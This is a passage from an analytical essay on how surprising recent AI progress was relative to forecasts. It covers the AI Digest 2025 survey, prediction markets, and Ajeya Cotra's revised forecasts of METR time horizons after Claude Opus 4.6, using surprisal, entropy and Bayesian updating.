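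Average accuracy can also hide a few very large surprises. Individual participants failed to beat a simple rule that predicted no change. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that moved slowly. A forecaster who took the no-change rule literally would have given an AI gold medal a probability of zero, which would have made the medal's surprisal infinite.

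Accuracy on the 38 short-run questions also didn't show whom to trust about the distant future. The correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero.

Another AI question, due to resolve in 2030, is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the experts' surprisal will be 3.2 bits lower than the superforecasters'. If he hasn't, it will be 0.12 bits higher.

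## The AI Digest survey for 2025: judging a whole set of forecasts

Between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, AI Digest, a website that explains and demonstrates AI, invited people to forecast eleven results for 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports 421 respondents after filtering. All four of the tournament's AI questions had surprised forecasters in the same direction, but in this survey the errors went both ways. We can therefore ask whether the results as a whole were more surprising than the forecasters should have expected.

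The organisers recruited through X, their mailing list and their own networks, so they reached people who already followed AI closely. According to Epoch AI, which helped analyse the results, 73% of respondents had some professional or academic experience in AI, though mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

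Five questions concerned benchmarks. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning engineering problems, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and a strong reference solution gets 1. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real bugs in Python software for a system to fix. Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions, OSWorld tests everyday computer use, and FrontierMath has several hundred very hard mathematics problems. Another question asked for the combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue times twelve) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The table leaves out four questions about risk levels, which are covered later.

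| Question | Figure given to respondents | Median forecast | Result | Share of 80% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined revenue | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
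| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | under 0.5% | 2% | 0.625% | 73% |

Some of these results are less reliable than they look. The RE-Bench score covers only five of the seven tasks. Epoch AI first reported 66.3% for OSWorld and later corrected it to 72.6%, so the share of intervals in that row may be based on the old figure.

### The spread of answers and a forecaster's own uncertainty

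Each median in the table is the median of the respondents' own medians, as AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* explains. It is tempting to take the spread of those answers as the width of the forecast and calculate a z-score from it. But the spread measures how much people disagreed with each other, and people can agree closely while each of them is very unsure. If we pool everybody's forecast distributions with equal weight,

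variance of the pooled forecast = average of the forecasters' own variances + variance of their means

The spread of the answers supplies only the second term.

Suppose that 400 people forecast the Cybench score. Their central estimates have a standard deviation of 5 points around 62%, and each person's own forecast is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 18 points. The result, 82%, is 20 points too high. Dividing by the spread gives a z-score of 4, a spectacular miss. For a typical respondent, however, the z-score is 20 ÷ 18, or 1.1, and for the pooled forecast it is also about 1.1. Someone who mistakenly divided by the standard error of the median, which shrinks as more people answer, would get about 64. (The two standard deviations are invented. They would put the result inside about 73% of the respondents' 80% intervals, close to the 70% that Epoch AI reports.)

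The spread can also exceed most people's own uncertainty if the respondents split into two groups. This happened on FrontierMath, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, with a reported score of 24%, up from a previous best of 2%. Epoch AI found that the median forecast was about 30 points below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10 points above it afterwards. The overall median of 40% was almost exactly right, but it was not the median of either group. Of the 413 people on the leaderboard, 138 had answered before the announcement and 275 after it. If FrontierMath had the same proportions and nearly all the early forecasts were below 40%, the overall median was only around the 25th percentile of the later forecasts. With fewer early respondents, it would have been higher and less accurate.

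The last column of the table gives the best evidence about individual uncertainty. Respondents could add an 80% interval to each forecast, and a little over a third of those who answered a question did so. Across the seven questions, about 77% of their 906 intervals contained the result, which is close to the intended 80% and much better than Carlini's readers are likely to do. However, all the respondents forecast the same seven outcomes, so the intervals are closer to seven independent observations than to 906. Respondents who chose to give intervals may also have been more careful than the rest.

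Metaculus collects full probability distributions, and two groups of its forecasters answered the same SWE-bench question. The ten forecasters in Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* (2025) had a median of 94.2% in February 2025, with the middle half of their distribution between 90.5% and 96.9%. Five forecasters on another Metaculus page had a median of 79.8%, with the middle half between 74.5% and 85.4%. If we treat both forecasts as normal distributions, the score of 80.9% has a z-score of about −2.8 for the first group and 0.1 for the second.

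Even the z-score of −2.8 exaggerates the surprise. On a normal curve, it corresponds to a probability of about 0.3% for a score of 80.9% or less, but the first crowd had given 0.4% to scores below 64.6% alone. The crowd's curve had a longer lower tail than a normal curve.

### How much surprise to expect

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates how dangerous a model's abilities could be, from low to critical. For each of four areas, respondents gave the probability that the highest rating would rise by the end of 2025. OpenAI dropped one area, persuasion, from the framework in April 2025, so that question couldn't be resolved. The other three resolved "yes". The last two columns are calculated from the median probabilities, as if they were one person's forecast.

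| Risk area | Median probability | Surprisal (bits) | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 60% | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 30% | 1.74 | 0.88 |
| Model autonomy | 65% | 0.62 | 0.93 |
| Total | | 3.10 | 2.79 |

Anyone who gives probabilities other than 0% and 100% will accumulate surprisal, and more of it with each question. A total of 3.1 bits is therefore only meaningful relative to the entropy, which is the expected total. Here the total was 0.3 bits above the entropy. If the three questions were independent, chance alone would typically move the total by about 0.8 bits. So this was an ordinary amount of surprise, even though one of the three results had seemed unlikely.

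But a forecaster can match the entropy without any skill. Somebody who knew nothing and answered 50% each time would have had exactly 3 bits of both surprisal and entropy, and would have slightly outscored the median forecaster. Comparing surprisal with entropy tests whether a forecaster was as uncertain as she should have been. To find out who forecast better, we have to compare forecasters' surprisals on the same questions.

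The total also depends on a disputed resolution. In May 2025 Binksmith and colleagues expected to resolve the chemical and biological question as ambiguous, because OpenAI had replaced the framework. Epoch AI later counted it as "yes", since GPT-5.2 seemed to meet the old definition of high risk by giving useful help to people with only basic training. Epoch AI thinks respondents mainly underestimated how much models could help non-experts. It thinks many were right that models would struggle to invent new threats, which was the other way to meet the definition. Without this question, the surprisal falls to 1.4 bits and the entropy to 1.9, so the results as a whole become less surprising than expected.

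The survey's medians aren't enough to calculate an entropy for the benchmarks, but probabilities from prediction markets are. Traders in Manifold's *What will be the best performance on SWE-bench Verified* and four companion markets bet on bands of scores. The table shows their probabilities in mid-February 2025. The surprisals and entropies are calculated from these probabilities, rescaled where they added up to 101%.

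| Market and band that came true | Probability | Surprisal (bits) | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, RE-Bench, 1.0–1.2 | 20% | 2.32 | 2.48 |
| Manifold, SWE-bench Verified, 75–85% | 24% | 2.07 | 2.27 |
| Manifold, Cybench, 75–85% | 20% | 2.32 | 2.52 |
| Manifold, OSWorld, 70–80% | 21% | 2.27 | 2.66 |
| Manifold, FrontierMath, 40–45% | 12% | 3.07 | 2.33 |
| Total | | 12.1 | 12.3 |

A surprisal of twelve bits means the outcome was as improbable as twelve heads in a row, but it is slightly less than these traders should have expected. Most of the surprisal comes from dividing each scale into six or seven bands. The markets were tiny, so the prices are weak evidence of what anyone believed, but they don't suggest that 2025 was a surprising year for benchmarks.

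FrontierMath was the most surprising of the five for the traders, although the survey's median for it was almost exact. The traders had put 59% of their probability on scores of 50% or more, probably in reaction to o3. They then overcorrected, and a later copy of the Manifold market shows 57% on a score below 35% and only 9% on the correct band. That gives a surprisal of 3.5 bits, compared with an entropy of 1.9 bits. On SWE-bench, however, Manifold traders later raised the probability of the correct band to 59%, which reduced the surprisal to 0.8 bits.

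### When the starting figure is wrong

The survey's largest error was on revenue, which reached $30.4 billion for the three companies, 1.9 times the median forecast. Part of this error came from the starting figure of $4.7 billion that the organisers had supplied, which combined $3.6 billion for OpenAI, reported in August 2024, with about $1 billion for Anthropic and $0.1 billion for xAI. By the end of 2024, according to Epoch AI, OpenAI was at about $5.5 billion and Anthropic at $0.9 billion, a total of about $6.4 billion without xAI.

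Revenue grows by multiplication, so logarithms separate the two errors cleanly. The median forecast implied growth by a factor of 16 ÷ 4.7, or 3.4. The actual factor was 30.4 ÷ 6.4, or 4.75. In natural logarithms,

ln(30.4 ÷ 16) = ln(6.4 ÷ 4.7) + ln(4.75 ÷ 3.4)

0.64 = 0.31 + 0.33

The starting figure explains about 48% of the miss and the growth rate about 52%. In dollars, the split depends on which we correct first. The starting figure accounts for $5.8 billion of the $14.4 billion error if we correct it first, and $8.1 billion if we correct the growth rate first.

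The split also depends on which revenue estimates we use. Adding xAI's $0.1 billion makes it almost exactly even. Using the rounder figures in Epoch AI's *New AI Companies Data Hub* (2025) ($5 billion for OpenAI and $1 billion for Anthropic) reduces the starting figure's share to 38%.

Epoch AI attributes more of the error to the growth rates respondents assumed. It notes that many respondents extrapolated twofold to threefold annual growth, and that tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion. But the median forecast implied a factor of 3.4, which would have given $21.8 billion.

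A different explanation is that people misread the question and forecast total revenue for 2025 instead of annualised revenue. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, did misread it. In her review on Planned Obsolescence, she writes that she predicted about $17 billion and at first blamed this confusion. She then realised that she had multiplied the starting figure by a growth factor she found plausible, so her forecast would have been the same either way. Epoch AI found that nine of the respondents' 33 explanations clearly referred to annualised revenue and only two referred to the full year.

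A careful reader could have avoided much of the error by using the dates and older figures in the survey materials. OpenAI's revenue had gone from $1.6 billion in December 2023 to $3.6 billion in August 2024, and Anthropic's from $0.1 billion in September 2023 to a projected $1 billion at the end of 2024. Extending both trends exponentially to December 2025 gives about $18 billion and $6 billion, or roughly $25 billion together. This calculation benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI's growth from June to August 2024 alone would have suggested a slowdown. But Epoch AI later found that both companies' revenue had followed exponential growth closely.

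Suppose a forecaster's uncertainty about growth has a standard deviation of 0.4 in natural logarithms (an invented figure). The whole miss then has a z-score of 1.6, but the part due to growth has a z-score of only 0.8. She should use the 0.8 to revise her view of how fast AI revenue grows. The rest of the miss is a reason to check the dates of figures she is given in future.

Wrong starting figures affected the benchmarks too. The organisers told respondents that the best Cybench score was 35%, because they didn't know that a US government institute had measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. On the log-odds scale, this 10-point gap accounts for about two fifths of the 20-point miss. Epoch AI suspects that respondents also expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores. On FrontierMath, the starting figure was too high. The 24% for o3 was OpenAI's own measurement, while the final result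 came from Epoch AI, whose best figure for o3 was 18.7%. People who answered after the announcement were about 10 points too high, and the starting figure explains roughly half of that.

### Should the SWE-bench result have changed anyone's mind?

SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark on which the median forecast was too high. Respondents had good reasons to be optimistic, because the new reasoning models seemed well suited to programming, companies were working specifically to raise this score, and benchmark scores often climb quickly once they pass the middle of the scale. Epoch AI accepts these arguments, finds the shortfall "slightly puzzling", and concludes that forecasters as a whole shouldn't update much.

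The normal model supports that conclusion. For a forecaster with the median forecast of 88% and an assumed standard deviation of 7 points, the result is 7.1 points below the forecast, which gives a z-score of −1.0. With a gain of 0.1, she lowers her estimate of the underlying level by 0.7 points and the Bayesian surprise is 0.08 bits. With a gain of 0.5, the figures are 3.6 points and 0.5 bits. In both cases she learns almost exactly as much as she should have expected to learn before seeing the result, because a z-score of 1 in either direction is a typical error. The respondents' intervals also support the conclusion, since 87% of them contained the score.

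This doesn't hold for everybody. The Metaculus crowd that expected 94.2% had a z-score of −2.8, and with a gain of 0.1 its Bayesian surprise would be 0.56 bits, about seven times the amount expected under the model. Epoch AI also says that individuals may need to update even if the group doesn't.

The result may reflect the test more than the systems. In early 2025 one Manifold trader argued that a score above 90% was likely if 3% of the problems were faulty, but unlikely if 7% were. Epoch AI doubted that faulty problems explained the result. Separate analyses had estimated the error rate at 5% to 10%, and 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model.

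Later evidence makes faulty tests a much better explanation. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. As The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full 500. If those tests rejected every correct solution, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, below the median forecast of 88%. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which can raise their scores and may explain how they solved some of the faulty ones.

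We can add this to the hypothesis space. Suppose a forecaster in February 2025 gave a 20% chance to "faulty tests cap the score at about 84%". She thought a result between 75% and 85% had a probability of 0.7 with such a cap and 0.125 without it. The prior and likelihoods are invented, but weighting the likelihoods by the prior gives the 24% on Manifold. The result would then raise her belief in a cap from 20% to 58%, a Bayesian surprise of 0.5 bits. So she could reasonably have learned quite a lot about SWE-bench from the score, even though she learned little about AI progress from it.

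### What accurate medians teach

The survey's median forecasts for benchmarks were good on the whole. A forecast of no change from the figures given to respondents would have missed SWE-bench by 26 points and Cybench by 47. The medians were considerably better than the 2021 MATH forecasts, though respondents had to look only a year ahead and some had already seen o3.

Forecasters can still learn from a result they expected, because it narrows their uncertainty, but what they learn depends on the question. AI Futures Project notes that the median respondent expected human-level machine intelligence in 2030 and was about right on benchmarks, which would "naively" suggest that the world is on track for 2030. But an accurate benchmark forecast supports that date only if people who expect a later one would have forecast the benchmarks worse.

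Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, but they were not more accurate than those who expected them later. Their average accuracy was −0.014 on the survey's scale, where higher is better, compared with 0.059 for the later group. Individual respondents' accuracy ranged from about −6 to 2, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. If the benchmark results favoured the earlier date by a Bayes factor of, say, 1.2, someone who had thought both views equally likely would raise their probability for the earlier date only from 50% to 55%, a Bayesian surprise of 0.006 bits.

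People can also agree about benchmarks but disagree about what they mean. Epoch AI contrasts Lifland, who expected human-level AI fairly soon, with Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, who has argued that it is decades away. According to Epoch AI, they disagree mainly about how well benchmarks track progress towards human-level AI. RE-Bench tasks, for example, are tidy and give quick feedback, while real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks at once. A score of 1.13 when the crowd expected 1.1 therefore doesn't resolve their disagreement.

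## Claude Opus 4.6 and the 24-hour forecast: one result, two very different updates

Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey for 2025, published her forecasts for 2026 on 14 January. Seven weeks later she reconsidered two of them because METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had tested Anthropic's new model, Claude Opus 4.6. She raised one forecast more than fourfold and left the other unchanged.

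METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon. A model with a five-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person five hours, however long the model takes. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that METR would have reported by 31 December 2026. Her median was 24 hours and her 20th percentile was 15 hours. At her 80th percentile, the horizon would be too long for METR to measure precisely, but "probably around 40 hours". Claude Opus 4.5 held the record at the time, at 4 hours 49 minutes. She also gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research and development by the same date. She would count the work as fully automated if the leading AI company could fire its entire technical staff and its technical progress would slow by less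 than 25%.

METR published a horizon of about 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6 on 20 February and corrected it to about 12 hours on 3 March. Two days later, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecasts for software engineering already felt "much too conservative". She now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it. Her probability of full automation was still 10%.

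### Fitting a curve to three percentiles

Cotra's three percentiles don't determine a whole distribution, but they suggest a lognormal one, in which the logarithm of the horizon follows a normal curve. The median of 24 hours is much closer to 15 than to 40, so a normal curve fits the horizon itself badly. In ratios, the median is almost exactly in the middle, since 24 is 1.6 times 15 and 40 is 1.67 times 24. A lognormal distribution also suits a quantity that grows by doubling.

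In a normal distribution, the 20th and 80th percentiles lie 0.842 standard deviations either side of the mean. The standard deviation of the log horizon is therefore

(ln 40 − ln 15) ÷ (2 × 0.842) = 0.58

which means that one standard deviation is a factor of about 1.8.

The curve is much less reliable above 40 hours. It gives only a 0.7% probability to a horizon above 100 hours, but Cotra gave 10% to full automation. It is hard to see how AI could replace a company's whole technical staff with a horizon below 100 hours. If she agreed, she must have given at least 10% to horizons above 100 hours, so her real upper tail was far fatter than the lognormal's. The same problem made Minerva's odds on MATH hard to state.

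### What a December forecast implies for February

Cotra made no forecast for February, so we have to derive one. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 on 24 November 2025. If the log horizon rises in a straight line from 4.82 hours on that date to 24 hours on 31 December 2026, the horizon doubles about every 174 days. Opus 4.6 came out 73 days into those 402 days, when the line is at

4.82 × (24 ÷ 4.82)^(73/402) = 6.5 hours

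The measured 12 hours was 1.8 times as long. In natural logarithms the deviation is ln(12 ÷ 6.5), or 0.61.

A small part of this came from a change in the test. On 29 January, two weeks after Cotra's forecast, METR replaced its suite of 170 tasks with one of 228. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes on the new suite, up from 289 on the old one. If the line starts from 320 minutes, it reaches 7.0 hours in February, and the deviation falls to 0.54.

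The derived forecast also needs a spread, which depends on the source of the December uncertainty. If progress is subject to independent monthly shocks, variance grows in proportion to time. By early February, 18% of the December variance has accumulated, which gives a standard deviation of 0.58 × √0.18, or 0.25. If growth is steady but Cotra doesn't know the rate, the standard deviation itself grows in proportion to time and is only about 0.11 in February. If she is unsure how capable the best systems already are, the standard deviation is 0.58 from the start. Her three percentiles are compatible with all of these. Monthly shocks seem the most natural default, because new models arrive irregularly and some are much better than others.

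### How noisy was the 12 hours?

METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. The curve gives a task that takes a person time t a success probability of

1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

where h is the 50% time horizon and β determines how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval for h runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Treating the error as lognormal, we get a standard deviation of (ln 66 − ln 5.3) ÷ 3.92, or 0.64. But the interval is lopsided. The lower half on its own implies 0.42 and the upper half 0.87.

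The 6.5 hours implied by Cotra's forecast lies inside this interval. The measurement error is larger than her entire uncertainty about the figure METR would report in December. Unless she expected METR's new tasks to make its estimates much more precise, her 20th and 80th percentiles were too close together.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows how much the estimate for Opus 4.6 depends on choices in the analysis. The ratios in the table are calculated, and the 8.4-hour figure is calculated from METR's adjusted estimate for the same curve.

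| Estimate for Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon | Ratio to the implied 6.5 hours |
|---|---|---|
| As first published | 14.5 hours | 2.2 |
| Corrected on 3 March | 12.0 hours | 1.8 |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as solved | 9 hours | 1.4 |
| Same slope β for every model | 8.4 hours | 1.3 |
| Adjusted for errors in task lengths | 7.6 hours | 1.2 |
| Private tasks only | 7.2 hours | 1.1 |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in task lengths | 5.3 hours | 0.8 |

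The March correction removed a penalty on steep curves that METR had left in its fitting procedure by mistake. The penalty made every curve too shallow, which raised the 50% horizons of the strongest models.

The third row gives the model extra successes, yet its horizon falls. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails very easy tasks, and the curve can fit those failures only by becoming shallower, which makes it reach 50% later. METR's suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the far end of the curve. Of the curves METR tested, the one with a common slope best predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting.

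Estimates of task length are noisy too. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses are within a factor of four. The longest estimates are therefore likely to be too high, and a model that solves those tasks gets too much credit. METR's adjustment for this is very uncertain, and METR can't rule out that the true effect on leading models is zero.

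The private-only row leaves out the public tasks, which make up about 15% of the total. Removing them changes most models' 50% horizons by 5% to 10%, but it lowers Opus 4.6's by 40%, almost entirely because of RE-Bench, the machine-learning problems that also featured in the survey for 2025. On four of them, Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86% to 100% of attempts, compared with 0% to 50% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are probably genuine. Even so, a handful of tasks determines whether the result is nearly double the implied forecast or 10% above it.

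The 0.64 figure may overstate the noise. METR's interval describes how the estimate might change with an entirely new set of tasks, but Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 attempted the same tasks. An unrepresentative selection would distort both horizons, so part of the error should cancel when we compare them.

### What the score alone supports

We can now apply the normal model from the discussion of noisy measurements, with log horizons in place of scores. Under monthly shocks, the deviation is 0.61, the forecast spread 0.25 and the measurement error 0.64, so

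z = 0.61 ÷ √(0.25² + 0.64²) = 0.9

K = 0.25² ÷ (0.25² + 0.64²) = 0.13

A forecaster with these assumptions should treat 13% of the deviation as real, which raises her estimate of the true February horizon from 6.5 to 7.0 hours. If later shocks are independent of earlier ones, her December median rises by the same factor, from 24 to 26 hours.

The table repeats the calculation for the other assumptions, using both the average measurement error and the smaller error from the lower half of METR's interval. The lower half matters because the question is whether the true horizon could be well below 12 hours.

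| Source of the December uncertainty | Spread in February | Measurement error | z | K | December median afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly shocks | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.9 | 0.13 | 26 hours |
| Monthly shocks | 0.25 | 0.42 | 1.3 | 0.26 | 28 hours |
| Unknown steady growth rate | 0.11 | 0.64 | 0.9 | 0.03 | 26 hours |
| Unknown steady growth rate | 0.11 | 0.42 | 1.4 | 0.06 | 29 hours |
| Unknown present level | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.7 | 0.45 | 32 hours |
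| Unknown present level | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 36 hours |

In the growth-rate rows, K is tiny but the December median changes by a normal amount, because a small revision of the growth rate compounds over the rest of the year.

The score was not very surprising under any of these assumptions. In the first row, a result at least this high had a probability of about 1 in 5. Leaving out the measurement error would have given a z-score of 2.5 and a probability of about 1 in 140.

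The noise also limits how much anyone could learn about December. If METR had measured the 12-hour horizon exactly, a forecaster who believed in monthly shocks should have moved their December forecast to 44 hours. One who believed in steady growth at an unknown rate should have moved theirs to about 700 hours, because the horizon would have doubled every eight weeks since November. With the actual noise, the two forecasts are nearly the same.

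### How Cotra got from 24 hours to over 100

If Cotra's median moved from 24 to 100 hours and her spread stayed at 0.58, the divergence of the new forecast from the old one is

½ × [ln(100 ÷ 24) ÷ 0.58]² = 3.0 nats, or 4.4 bits

By comparison, the score alone supports changing the December forecast by about 0.01 bits in the first row of the table and 0.27 bits in the fifth.

The 4.4 bits figure is rough. Cotra's guess was "over" 100 hours, and she had probably become less certain, since she called software abilities at the end of the year very hard to bound. If her spread grew to 1.0, the divergence would be 5.0 bits. It would be smaller if her January forecast had a fat upper tail. For the single belief that the horizon will exceed 100 hours, moving from the lognormal's 0.7% to 50% gives 2.6 bits, but moving from 10% to 50% gives only 0.7. The question had also changed slightly. In January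 she forecast the longest horizon METR would report, and in March she guessed what it would be if METR could measure it.

Cotra explains most of the gap between the score and the revision in the notes to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January she had used a rule of thumb of two doublings a year. METR's original paper had found a doubling time of 118 days since 2024, which would have given her a forecast of 43 hours. During 2025 alone the horizon had doubled about every 3.5 months, which would have given 54 hours. She had also counted growth only from January, though Opus 4.5 came out in November.

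She doesn't show how she got 100 hours, but we can reconstruct it from these corrections. We calculated all the figures below except the 24 hours.

| Step | Horizon in December | Share of the total rise (in logarithms) |
|---|---|---|
| January median | 24 hours | – |
| Use the pace of 2025, counting from 24 November | 66 hours | 70% |
| Use the new suite's figure for Opus 4.5 | 73 hours | 7% |
| Start from Opus 4.6 at 12 hours instead | 102 hours | 23% |

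The new score accounts for less than a quarter of the rise, even if we take the 12 hours at face value, which Cotra said she didn't. Seventy per cent comes from a faster trend that she could have used in January. The release seems to have done more to prompt her to re-examine her forecast than to provide evidence for the new one. That is a legitimate way to learn from a surprise, but the evidence from Opus 4.6 doesn't account for all 4.4 bits.

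The faster trend may not continue. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly increases between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so a modest improvement can take a model from one to the other. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. His estimates also predicted unseen results better under proper scoring rules. The doubling time since 2024 includes this easy range, so it may overstate how fast horizons will grow at longer lengths. The figure for 2025 alone is less affected, because METR already put the horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released that February, at about an hour.

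### The long tasks and the very large projects

Cotra also gave more direct evidence. METR's suite had 19 software tasks with estimated lengths of more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once in six attempts, including four that it solved every time.

METR calculated the 12-hour horizon partly from these tasks, so this is largely the same evidence, even though it sounds more impressive. "At least once in six" is also a generous standard. We would expect a model with an independent 20% chance on every attempt to solve 14 of 19 tasks at least once. We can calculate from Cotra's counts that Opus 4.6's average success rate on the long tasks was between 30% and 65%, which is about what a 12-hour horizon predicts. People had been timed on only five of the 19 tasks, so the lengths of the rest are guesses. The counts are a useful check that the model's ability at long tasks isn't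 just an artifact of the curve, but they don't justify a further update on top of the score.

Her other evidence came from outside the suite. AI agents had written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) and had ported a large game, each of which would take a person weeks or months. Cotra concluded that the horizon was already above 100 hours on extremely well-specified tasks. In March, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* similarly gave a tentative estimate of at least a month for software tasks that are easy to check.

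This evidence is new, but it comes from a different kind of task, one more precisely specified than METR's. Nobody counts the large projects that agents failed, so a few successes can't establish a 50% success rate. A commenter on the Redwood Research essay argued that agents do well on such projects partly because the work is easy to divide and delegate. The projects make a 100-hour horizon in December more plausible, particularly if METR's longer tasks resemble them, but the corrected trend had already closed most of the gap.

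Cotra thinks divisibility could distort the measure. Ten people can't sensibly share the work of debugging a single test, but a month-long project divides naturally into parts. She compares many large software projects to "a bunch of few-week tasks in a trenchcoat". If so, an agent that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size by dividing them up, and the measured horizon could rise sharply. Her colleague Tom Cunningham has suggested using the time a large team would need instead of the time one person would need. The two have been nearly the same for METR's tasks so far, since few exceed 20 hours, but they could soon diverge.

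### Why the 10% stayed at 10%

Cotra's probability of full automation didn't change, so the Bayesian surprise for that forecast is zero. Taken literally, this means that everything she had learned since January was equally likely whether or not AI research would be fully automated by December. That would be odd, because one would expect faster progress if full automation were that close.

The two forecasts are even harder to reconcile when combined. Suppose again that full automation requires a horizon above 100 hours. In January she gave only a 20% chance to horizons above 40 hours, and so at most 20% to horizons above 100 hours. Her 10% chance of full automation therefore implied that, given a horizon above 100 hours, the chance of automation was at least 50%. In March she thought a horizon above 100 hours was more likely than not, so the same 10% implied a conditional chance of at most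 20%. If she had kept that conditional chance at 50%, her overall probability of automation would have risen to at least 25%.

Her argument about divisible projects gives a reason for the change. If large projects are bundles of smaller ones, an AI can reach a 100-hour horizon more easily, and reaching it means less. She also thought automation would require "research judgment" and creativity, which METR's suite hardly tests, and that it was much more likely within three to five years than in 2026. Ramez Naam later made a stronger version of this case in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He cites data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI, and argues that systems manage far shorter tasks in real research than on benchmarks and that the gap is growing.

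Cotra may also have made a small update that the 10% doesn't show. After January several forecasters, including some who generally expect faster progress than she does, told her that 10% seemed a bit high, but by March it felt right to her "again". If she had privately drifted down to a hypothetical 7% and then come back, the return was an update of about 0.01 bits. She also wrote that, for the first time, she saw no solid trend that could be extrapolated to rule out automation soon, a change that the 10% doesn't reflect.

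When a belief is this improbable, even a substantial update is small in bits. If the new evidence was twice as probable in a world heading for full automation as in one that wasn't, the probability of full automation should have risen from 10% to 18%. Christiano's Olympiad plan implied the same Bayes factor, 2, for transformative AI. The update from 10% to 18% would have been 0.04 bits, a hundredth of the change in the horizon forecast.

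The wording of the automation question also matters. In a later essay on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra distinguishes three thresholds. AI reaches adequacy in a field when it can make at least some progress without any people, parity when removing the AI would slow the field more than removing the people, and supremacy when the field would speed up if the people left. Her 25% test is somewhat beyond parity. She thinks AI research could be close to adequacy or even past it, and that changing the definition can double or triple a median forecast when the milestone is only a few years away. A forecaster asked about adequacy could reasonably have reacted more strongly to Opus 4.6, because long stretches of unsupervised software work are a large part of what adequacy requires.

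### What METR and others have measured since

The horizon forecast may never get a precise answer. Cotra pointed out in January that METR would need new tasks to measure even a 24-hour horizon. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the new suite as nearly saturated. On 8 May, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its running record of results, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Cotra's fitted curve had put 76% of its probability above 16 hours, so if the year ends with nothing more precise than "more than 16 hours", her forecast will have a surprisal of 0.4 bits whether the true horizon is 20 hours or 200.

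A comment on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* suggests that METR may eventually be able to tell whether AI makes researchers ten times as productive, but not whether AI's time horizon exceeds 200 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) likewise reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving quickly and getting harder to measure.

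In January, Cotra had also named five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones with about a 20% chance. In her August review on Planned Obsolescence (2026), she counted two of the easier tasks as done: finishing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest problem of the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad. A third, making a simple visual novel, was probably done too. Of the harder tasks, only writing a publishable mathematics paper was arguably done. She concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted.

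The count alone is weaker evidence than that. About 60% of the forecast period had passed by 13 August, so if successes were spread evenly, she should have expected about 2.4 of the easier tasks and 0.6 of the harder ones by then. The actual numbers were about three and at most one, only a little ahead. The case for her conclusion is stronger if she expected most of the successes late in the year, which is reasonable when systems keep improving. She didn't think she should mechanically raise her probabilities for the extreme milestones, partly because she had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI.

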